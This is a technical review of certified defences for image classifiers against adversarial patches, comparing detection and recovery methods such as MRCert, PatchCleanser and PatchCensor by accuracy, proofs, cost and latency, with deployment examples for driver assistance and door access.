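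Masks can repeat, so a condition on four masks also covers smaller numbers.

Suppose a model labels a stop sign "stop" under any four masks, but a patch makes the model output "yield" whenever the patch is visible. Step 1 fails because the model outputs "yield" for the unmasked image and "stop" when a mask covers the patch. In step 2, the model outputs "stop" when a mask hides the patch, and still does after two further masks are added, so MRCert returns "stop". When a mask leaves the patch visible, the model outputs "yield", but adding a mask over the patch changes the output to "stop", so MRCert rejects "yield".

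One further mask would be enough against a single patch, as in double masking. The second further mask protects against images with two patches. If the first mask covers neither patch and the patches are far apart, one further mask can hide only one of them, and the other could keep the answer at "yield" throughout. Two further masks can hide both patches and expose the wrong label. If no single mask hides both, step 3 finds a pair that does and returns "stop".

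MRCert uses two tests to decide whether to issue a certificate:

- If the label comes from step 1, every choice of three masks must give f(z).
- If the label comes from step 2, there must be a mask whose prediction stays the same under any three further masks.

MRCert issues no certificate for labels from steps 3 and 4.

To see why the test for step 2 is sufficient, let m be the mask it finds and L the label under m. For any image w in A(z), let n be a mask that hides the region where w differs from z. The two images are identical under m and n, so the model labels w as L under m, n and any two further masks.

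Steps 1, 2 and 3 each accept a label only if it remains the prediction under every choice of two masks, applied either alone or on top of the masks already in place. One such choice is m and n, which gives L, so these steps cannot accept any other label for w. MRCert also never reaches step 4 on w, because m and n satisfy the condition in step 3 if they are different and the condition in step 2 if they are the same mask. Every image in A(z), including the unseen clean image, therefore receives the label L. Unlike the detection proof, this proof does not require the clean image to pass any check.

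For round-trip certification, the tester checks that the prediction on the clean image is f(x) under every choice of four masks. If this holds, then for any patched version, masking the patch gives the prediction f(x), and adding any three more masks doesn't change it. Step 2 checks this same condition, so every patched version gets a certificate.

The preprint states its certification rule in two slightly different ways. Its main formula ties each test to the step that produced the label, as in the list above, whereas its theorem accepts an image that passes either test. The round-trip guarantee requires the theorem's version, because a patch might leave all the one-mask and two-mask predictions at "stop" but change a three-mask prediction. The label would then come from step 1, and the image would fail the test for that step but pass the other one.

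Zhou and colleagues also sketch an extension to N patches, which would require agreement under 2N masks for round-trip certification. They leave the formal proof for later work.

### Results on clean images

Zhou and colleagues compare MRCert with two defences on ImageNet. The first, *PatchCURE* (2023), is a masking-based recovery framework that lets the defender trade off robustness, accuracy and speed. The second is the voting defence from *CrossCert*, which uses strips 19 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues added the per-input test of Yatsura and colleagues to this second defence. MRCert and PatchCURE use the same vision transformer, fine-tuned on images with one or two masks.

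| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 16 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | not possible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| 32 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |

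MRCert's clearest advantage over voting is its clean accuracy, which is about ten points higher. By the bound given earlier, at most 18.7% of random clean images have a patched version that MRCert certifies with a wrong label, compared with 28.6% for voting. The voting baseline is not unusually weak, since *ViP* has nearly the same results for a 32-pixel patch, with a clean accuracy of 70.8% and a certified accuracy of 41.4%.

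MRCert also has the higher round-trip certified accuracy, by 8.2 points at 16 pixels and 3.5 at 32. At 32 pixels, voting certifies slightly more clean images than MRCert. PatchCURE certifies more than either, probably because its test requires agreement under only two masks, while MRCert's requires three. PatchCURE's lead over MRCert grows from about 6 points at 16 pixels to 14 at 32.

In all the defences that allow it, round-trip certification becomes much harder as patches grow, because larger patches can affect more votes. If a 19-pixel-wide strip starts at every pixel across a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. A clean image then needs a lead of more than 100 votes for ordinary certification and more than 200 for the round trip. If all the other votes go to one rival, the winning class needs at least 163 of the 224 votes for ordinary certification and 213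 for the round trip.

A 48-pixel patch, which covers 4.6% of the image, touches 66 strips. The lead would have to exceed 264 votes, but there are only 224. Zhou and colleagues report that neither voting nor PatchCURE can certify any image of this size against two patches of 48 pixels or more. They also note that MRCert's round-trip condition is the same as PatchCURE's condition for two patches, so MRCert's round-trip certified accuracy at that patch size should also be zero.

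The results are better on easier datasets. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, MRCert's round-trip certified accuracy is 87.4% at 16 pixels and 66.7% at 32, compared with 80.5% and 57.3% for voting. On CIFAR-10, MRCert's accuracy is higher at 16 pixels (63.3% compared with 56.9%), but voting's is slightly higher at 32 pixels (28.6% compared with 28.2%).

### Results on attacked images

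Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 random images from each dataset, with the same numbers of random starts and steps as in their HiCert attacks. They used gradients from the model shared by MRCert and PatchCURE and kept the worst patched version of each image. On ImageNet, the undefended model labelled only 14.6% of these versions correctly with 16-pixel patches and none with 32-pixel patches.

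| Patch width | Defence | Right label | Right label and certified | Certified with the right label, among images that fool the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 62.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 67.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 49.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 62.2% | 0% | 0% |

At 16 pixels, the model mislabelled 427 of the 500 patched images, and MRCert certified the right label for about 150 of those 427 (35.1%). The 427 include images that the model would have mislabelled even without a patch, so MRCert's success rate on images where the patch caused the error is probably higher.

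PatchCURE has zeros in the last column because its test requires the masked predictions to match the model's label for the whole image, and that column includes only images for which this label is wrong. PatchCURE can therefore never certify the right label for them, whatever the attack. It still recovers the right label more often than MRCert at both patch sizes, so a user who wants the best answer under a one-patch attack and does not need a certificate would do better with PatchCURE.

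MRCert's certified shares of 44.2% and 24.8% are above its round-trip figures of 38.7% and 15.6%, as expected if the round-trip figures are lower bounds. The attack aimed to fool the underlying model and did not account for MRCert's recovery steps. An attack designed to prevent certificates might bring the certified shares closer to the bounds. The reported measures count only certificates with the correct label, so they do not show how many of MRCert's certificates have a wrong one.

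Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on a single Nvidia 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 41 hours for *CrossCert* and 38 to 40 for PatchCleanser. These times are acceptable for testing stored images, but a camera recording 30 frames per second produces more than 70 frames in 2.4 seconds. Zhou and colleagues leave a faster implementation and tests with a wider range of base models for future work.

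MRCert is a preprint. The evidence for its practical use comes from one group's experiments with one type of base model, though the proofs are short and readers can check them.

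## Choosing between a statistical and a per-input guarantee

Per-input certificates are still scarce. MRCert can guarantee a certificate under every attack for fewer than half of ImageNet images, even when patches are only 16 pixels wide. For many uses, the realistic choice is therefore between a detector, which sometimes raises an alert, and a recovery defence, which always returns an answer. A recovery defence does not necessarily provide per-input certificates. Zhou and colleagues showed that PatchCleanser and PatchCURE normally cannot certify an image once a patch has changed the model's answer.

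### The case for detection in 2023

Huang and colleagues argue that a lightweight statistical guarantee is more practical than recovery. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, they list a certified accuracy of 69.4% for PatchCensor and 22.9% for BagCert, the best recovery method in their table. BagCert labels only 45.2% of clean images correctly. They acknowledge that the two methods offer different guarantees, but consider the gap large enough to matter in practice.

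They give several further reasons. PatchCensor works with an existing vision transformer, whereas the recovery methods they tested need special training that lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It can handle patches covering up to a quarter of the image, a size at which they could hardly get the recovery methods to train. It also copes better with small objects. Finally, a warning may be better than a forced guess where a fallback exists. A driving assistant, for example, can hand over to the driver or act cautiously.

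Most of these arguments concern one family of recovery methods, which classify small parts of the picture separately and combine the results. A detector hides only one small region from its model, so that model predictably does better.

PatchCleanser also gives the model most of the image, but the comparison omits it. Huang and colleagues explain that they did not know of it when they finished their draft. They describe it as a detection method that extends their own approach beyond transformers, but it is a recovery method and never raises an alert.

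### Small objects

Huang and colleagues also ran recovery defences on the shrunken CIFAR-10 pictures described earlier. They retrained the recovery models on these pictures and measured certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch:

| Width of the shrunken picture | PatchCensor | PatchGuard | Voting over strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (original) | 88.9% | 53.2% | 51.9% |
| 28 pixels | 84.5% | 44.7% | 42.2% |
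| 24 pixels | 77.9% | 33.2% | 31.0% |
| 20 pixels | 66.6% | 10.8% | 1.0% |

When pictures are shrunk to 20 pixels, strip voting still labels 67% of the clean ones correctly but can certify almost none of them. With four-pixel strips and a five-pixel patch, certification requires the winning label to lead by about 16 votes. At this size, nine of the 32 strips contain only padding. If those nine abstain, 23 votes remain, and the winner can lose at most three of them to a rival, compared with eight in the original picture.

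The pattern is similar on larger photographs. Huang and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures by how much of the picture the object's bounding box fills. In the fifth with the smallest objects, PatchCensor certified 51.0% of pictures, PatchGuard 18.7% and strip voting 11.0%. On PartImageNet, where they measured the largest part of each object instead of the bounding box, the figures were 72.6%, 24.2% and 16.2%.

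This is good evidence against classifying small fragments, but weaker evidence against recovery in general. PatchCleanser has the same difficulty in a milder form. Xiang and colleagues found that its certified accuracy generally rises with object size, though size does not fully explain the large differences between classes. PatchCleanser certifies every test image of a hamster but only 4% of those of an Appenzeller, a breed of dog.

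If the patch covers the whole object, a recovery defence can only guess from the background. An alert would be more useful, but one of PatchCensor's masks also hides the object. If the model then guesses wrong, the image fails certification and PatchCensor cannot guarantee an alert. HiCert can still guarantee one if the wrong guess has low confidence.

Sometimes the operator can change the objects instead of the defence. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues gave each digit its own colour, so that even a two-pixel strip helped identify it. The share of images that strip voting could certify rose from 52.8% to 86.0%. They suggest giving traffic signs more varied textures for the same reason.

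### Recovery with nearly undamaged accuracy

PatchCleanser labels 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same transformer without a defence. It certifies 62.1% against a 2% patch, so PatchCensor's lead of 46.5 points over BagCert shrinks to 7.3 points over PatchCleanser. For PatchCURE, the figures below are those from the MRCert experiments. All the rows are for 32-pixel patches on ImageNet:

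| Defence | Guarantee | Clean images with the right label and no alert | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCensor, with extra training | detection | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | detection | 42.4% | 82.0% |
| Minority Reports, lenient setting | detection | about 84% | about 60% |
| PatchCleanser | recovery | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | recovery | 81.4% | 53.4% |

The row for Minority Reports comes from a test by Xiang and colleagues, who ran that detector and PatchCleanser with the same masks. It is the fairest of these comparisons because differences in masks cannot explain the result. The detector reached 74.3% certified accuracy in its most protective setting. When the researchers relaxed this setting until the detector's clean accuracy matched PatchCleanser's 84%, its certified accuracy fell to about 60%, roughly the same as PatchCleanser's.

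The detector's advantage came from abstaining on more clean images. When both defences correctly classified the same share of clean images, the detector had no advantage, and PatchCleanser still had the stronger guarantee.

In principle, detection should be easier to certify, because any image that passes the two-mask test also has the right label under every single mask, which is what a strict detector needs. With the same model and masks, the strict detector therefore certifies at least as many images as double masking. Always giving an answer, as double masking does, reduces the share of images certified from 74.3% to 62.1%.

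Training matters about as much as the type of guarantee. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, PatchCensor's certified accuracy is 84.1% in its main comparison and 88.9% in its object-size experiment. PatchCleanser's is 77.5%, or 89.1% if its model has been trained on partly hidden pictures. On ImageNet, the same training raises PatchCleanser's certified accuracy only from 59.4% to 62.1%. PatchCleanser can therefore also run on an existing model, so avoiding retraining is only a weak reason to choose detection.

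Xiang and colleagues also attacked PatchCleanser's underlying model on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ten patch positions and 200 steps per attack. PatchCleanser still labelled 69.9% of the attacked images correctly, whereas the undefended model got none right. The certified accuracy on these images was 63.6%, so the guarantee understates the true worst-case accuracy by at most about six points.

### A claim of recovery from a single round of masks

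*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that would settle the debate in favour of recovery. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, it reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, without alerts and with only one round of masking.

CertMask places its masks so that every possible patch is hidden by k of them, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If all masked predictions agree, it returns their common label. If they disagree and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class, on the assumption that these are the k predictions the patch could not affect. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

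The theorems in the conference paper concern how many masks are necessary and where to put them. They do not show that the vote returns the right label, and a small example with four masks and k = 1 suggests that it can return the wrong one. A model labels a stop sign "stop" under every mask, and the attacker adds a patch that only the fourth mask hides. The attacker changes the first prediction to "yield" and leaves the others alone, so the four predictions are yield, stop, stop and stop. The rule returns "yield" because it is the only class that appears exactly once.

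A better voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose the four answers are yield, yield, stop and stop. They could come from a stop sign with a patch that only the fourth mask hides, or from a yield sign with a patch that only the first mask hides. In both cases the model may have been right under every mask before the attack. Any rule that uses only these four labels gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Double masking uses a second round to distinguish such cases. On the attacked stop sign, adding the fourth mask to the first shows that "yield" is wrong.

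CertMask's 75.5% therefore looks more like a detection figure. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues obtained for strict detection with the same patch size. Another sign is that CertMask reports the same certified accuracy for a 3% patch, 78.6%, with one set of masks and with that set repeated six times. A tester would get this result by checking only whether the model is right under each single mask.

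The conference paper does not spell out its certification procedure, so the claim might still hold under some further condition. Without a proof for the voting step, it would be unwise to rely on CertMask where a wrong answer is dangerous.

### Large patches and segmentation

The argument about large patches holds up better. The sizes that Xiang and colleagues tested include 64 and 112 pixels, which match two rows of PatchCensor's results on ImageNet:

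| Patch width | Share of the picture | PatchCensor | PatchCensor, extra training | PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2.0% | 67.2% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | 56.4% | 60.5% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25.0% | 37.1% | 45.6% | 20.5% |

The gap between the last two columns grows from 7 points to 25, largely because of the size of the masks. For a 112-pixel patch, PatchCensor hides a square 128 pixels wide, or a third of the picture. PatchCleanser, with its usual 36 masks, needs squares 130 pixels wide, and its proof requires the classifier to give the right label even when two of them together hide 65% of the picture.

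Detection's higher certified accuracy comes with more false alerts. At the largest patch size, PatchCensor raises an alert on 52% of clean images even after extra training, whereas PatchCleanser labels more than 80% of clean images correctly in the same setting. An operator who expects few attacks may prefer PatchCleanser despite its lower certified accuracy.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape of the patch. When Xiang and colleagues prepared PatchCleanser for every rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, including long thin strips, its certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images fell to 49.8%, from 68.2% for squares. A defence that does well against square stickers may therefore do much worse against a strip of tape.

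For segmentation, the published evidence still favours detection over recovery. Yatsura and colleagues tested a version of their defence, Demasked Smoothing, for each task on ADE20K. The detection version certified 63.6% of pixels, with false alerts on about 20% of pixels. The recovery version certified 46.2%, even though it was tested against a patch with half the area of the one used for detection.

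The difference on clean images is even larger. The detector keeps the ordinary model's mean intersection over union of 53.1%, while the recovery version reaches 24.9%. The recovery version's votes are based on small parts of the scene, the same weakness that Huang and colleagues found in the older recovery methods for classification.

### A correct label without an alert

*CrossCert*, the 2024 paper by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, offers a compromise. Its defence can raise alerts like a detector, but for some images it also guarantees that every patched version will get the same label as the clean image and raise no alert.

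The idea is to compare two recovery defences, one based on masks and one on votes. In its simplest form, the system returns the label of one defence and raises an alert if the other disagrees. What it can guarantee depends on which of them certifies the clean image, assuming that both give that image the right label:

- If both certify it, neither label can change. The two always agree, so the system returns the right label and an attacker cannot force an alert.
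- If only one certifies it, that defence keeps the right label under attack. A patch may change the other label, but the disagreement then triggers an alert.
- If neither certifies it, a patch might change both labels to the same wrong one, and the system would report it without an alert.

The strongest guarantee therefore covers only the images that both defences can certify. Strip voting certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images against a 32-pixel patch, so in this simple form, a system that uses it as one of its two defences can rule out both errors and forced alerts for at most 41.2% of images.

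This guarantee is still statistical. The operator knows how many clean images are safe from forced alerts, but agreement between the two defences does not prove that a particular image is one of them. If neither defence certified the clean version of that image, a patch could have fooled both.

PatchCleanser could offer a simpler compromise, because its first round of masking is nearly the same as a detector's check. When the masked predictions disagree, the system could return the recovered label with a warning. Users could then inspect the image if they have time, or act on the label if they don't. The warning would mean that something is unusual about the image, but the label could still be correct.

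### What an alert costs

The published accuracies allow a rough comparison of losses. Let E be the loss from a wrong label without an alert and A the loss from an alert, including any mistakes the fallback makes.

On clean ImageNet images with the 2% masks and extra training, PatchCensor returns a wrong label without an alert on 6.5% of inputs and raises an alert on 24.1%. PatchCleanser returns a wrong label on 16.1%. The average costs per input are therefore

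detection: 0.065E + 0.241A, and recovery: 0.161E.

Detection is cheaper if A is less than about 40% of E. It prevents some errors but also withholds many correct answers.

Now suppose that an attacker patches every input and does as much damage as the guarantees allow. PatchCensor may return a wrong label on the 30.6% of images without a certificate and raise an alert on the other 69.4%. PatchCleanser may return a wrong label on 37.9%. The costs become

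detection: 0.306E + 0.694A, and recovery: 0.379E.

Detection is now cheaper only if A is less than about 11% of E. Mixing clean and attacked inputs gives the values in between:

| Inputs attacked | Detection is cheaper if an alert costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% of a wrong label |
| 10% | 33% of a wrong label |
| 50% | 18% of a wrong label |
| 100% | 11% of a wrong label |

These thresholds are specific to ImageNet and these two defences, and the attacked rows assume the worst case for both. The calculation also treats all wrong labels as equally harmful, which is rarely true. An operator can repeat it with local test images and a separate weight for the harm of each kind of error. In other settings, it should still be true that the more attacks an operator expects, the less harmful an alert has to be for detection to be worthwhile, because a patch can force alerts on images where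 it cannot force errors.

### How long an answer takes

The defence with the best accuracy may be too slow to use. Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser with four masks took 79 milliseconds per image on one graphics card and certified 44.3% of ImageNet images. Using 36 masks raised the certified share to 62.2% but increased the time to 672 milliseconds. The undefended transformer took 17 milliseconds.

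Those times are for clean images, where most masked predictions agree. An attacker can slow PatchCleanser down by making them disagree, since each prediction outside the majority triggers a second round of 36 masks. In the worst case, the 36 first-round predictions all differ and the algorithm runs the model 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 times. At 17 milliseconds per run, that takes about 22 seconds. Reusing results for the same pair of masks would roughly halve the time, and more graphics cards would reduce it further. For a system with a deadline, such a delay is as harmful as a forced alert.

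Xiang and colleagues describe a variant called challenger masking that limits this delay. It applies two masks with different predictions at once, the current candidate and a challenger. If the resulting prediction matches the challenger's, the challenger becomes the new candidate. Otherwise, it is discarded. The process continues until only one label is left. On an image that double masking can certify, a mask that hides the patch is never discarded or replaced, because the prediction stays correct when a second mask is added.

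Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 model runs, or about 1.2 seconds. Certified accuracy is the same as for double masking, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

Detectors need only one round, so an attacker cannot slow them down in this way. HiCert takes 155 milliseconds with 36 masks. PatchCensor's speed depends on its model. In a test on 1,000 images, the smallest of three transformers was the fastest and had the highest certified accuracy.

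CertMask also uses a single round, so the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks. Lyu and colleagues present this as a major reduction in computation, but their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for the 2% patch in their main ImageNet experiment. CertMask therefore needs almost as many model runs for every image as PatchCleanser needs in its worst case.

### A decision procedure

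Before comparing defences, the operator has to settle the largest patch to defend against, its possible shapes and whether there may be more than one. A guarantee for a single small square is worth little if the attacker can use two stickers. The choice then comes down to five questions:

1. Is there a fallback that can act in time? If not, an alert is just a missing answer, and the operator needs recovery. A fallback can be a person, a second sensor that the patch cannot affect, or a safe default such as leaving a door locked.
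2. What does an alert cost compared with a wrong answer? If it costs very little, detection is usually better. If it costs nearly as much, recovery is.
3. Can an attacker gain from forced alerts? If so, the operator should use the threshold for heavily attacked inputs. Recovery removes forced alerts altogether, while CrossCert removes them for some images.
4. Must the operator be able to defend a single decision? A statistical certificate cannot show that a patch left one particular answer unchanged. This calls for a per-input certificate from a voting defence or from MRCert, and a plan for the inputs that do not get one.
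5. How much time is allowed? The operator should measure the slowest answer that an attacker can cause, not just the average on clean images.

A system's requirements can conflict. For example, it may need an answer within 100 milliseconds and a certificate for each decision, but MRCert takes about 2.4 seconds to certify an image. The operator must then relax one requirement, or use a fast defence for the immediate decision and a slower one to review stored images.

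### Driver assistance

Detection is the better choice for a camera that reads speed limits and shows them to a human driver. After an alert, the display can stay blank, with the driver as the fallback. A blank display is much less harmful than one showing 100 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. A vandal could blank the display with a sticker, but would gain little by it.

PatchCensor still needs a model that suits road signs. Even after extra training, it raises an alert on 29% of clean German road signs with masks for a 2% patch. That rate may be acceptable if an alert only leaves the display blank, but not if every alert sounds a warning or hands control back to the driver, because drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

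Detection is also faster. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres in the 155 milliseconds that HiCert needs and 9 metres in the 672 milliseconds that PatchCleanser needs. If an attacker forces PatchCleanser to make all 1,296 predictions one after another, the car travels 300 metres before PatchCleanser finishes.

After an accident, investigators may want to know whether a sticker caused a particular reading. They cannot determine this from the detector's "verified" result. If the car stored the picture, they can run MRCert on it later, when a delay of a few seconds does not matter. A certificate would prove that a single patch of the assumed size did not change MRCert's label. If the car displayed a different label, that would suggest that the car's own model made a mistake or was attacked.

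A driverless car with no other reliable source for the speed limit needs a label even when someone has tampered with the sign. PatchCleanser or PatchCURE would be more suitable for that car, with a strict limit on computing time.

### Unattended access control

Judged only by the consequences of errors, detection would be enough for an unstaffed door that opens for people on a list. Recovery isn't needed on those grounds, even though nobody is there to respond to an alert, because the door can safely stay locked and ask for a card or a code. This delays most visitors by a few seconds, whereas a wrong "authorised" lets in an intruder.

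Detection is less attractive because the attacker can prepare. Huang and colleagues cite an attack that bypassed face authentication with a customised object in front of the camera. An intruder with a copy of the model can try many poses at home, then use the one that works at the door. A statistical certificate does not cover an attack chosen this way.

A per-input certificate does not depend on how the intruder chose the pose. The door could open automatically only if a voting defence or MRCert returns "authorised" with a certificate, and everyone else would need a card or code. A wait of 2.4 seconds is tolerable at a door. Round-trip certified accuracy on pictures of authorised people would show how often they could get in without a card or code even if someone had stuck a patch within the camera's view.

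Such a certificate does not help if the defence mistakes the intruder's unpatched face for an employee's, and an intruder can also search for a pose that causes this mistake. Glasses and a hat may count as two patches, which the proof does not cover. The accuracy figures for voting and MRCert come from photographs of objects and animals, so the operator would need new tests on faces before removing the guard.
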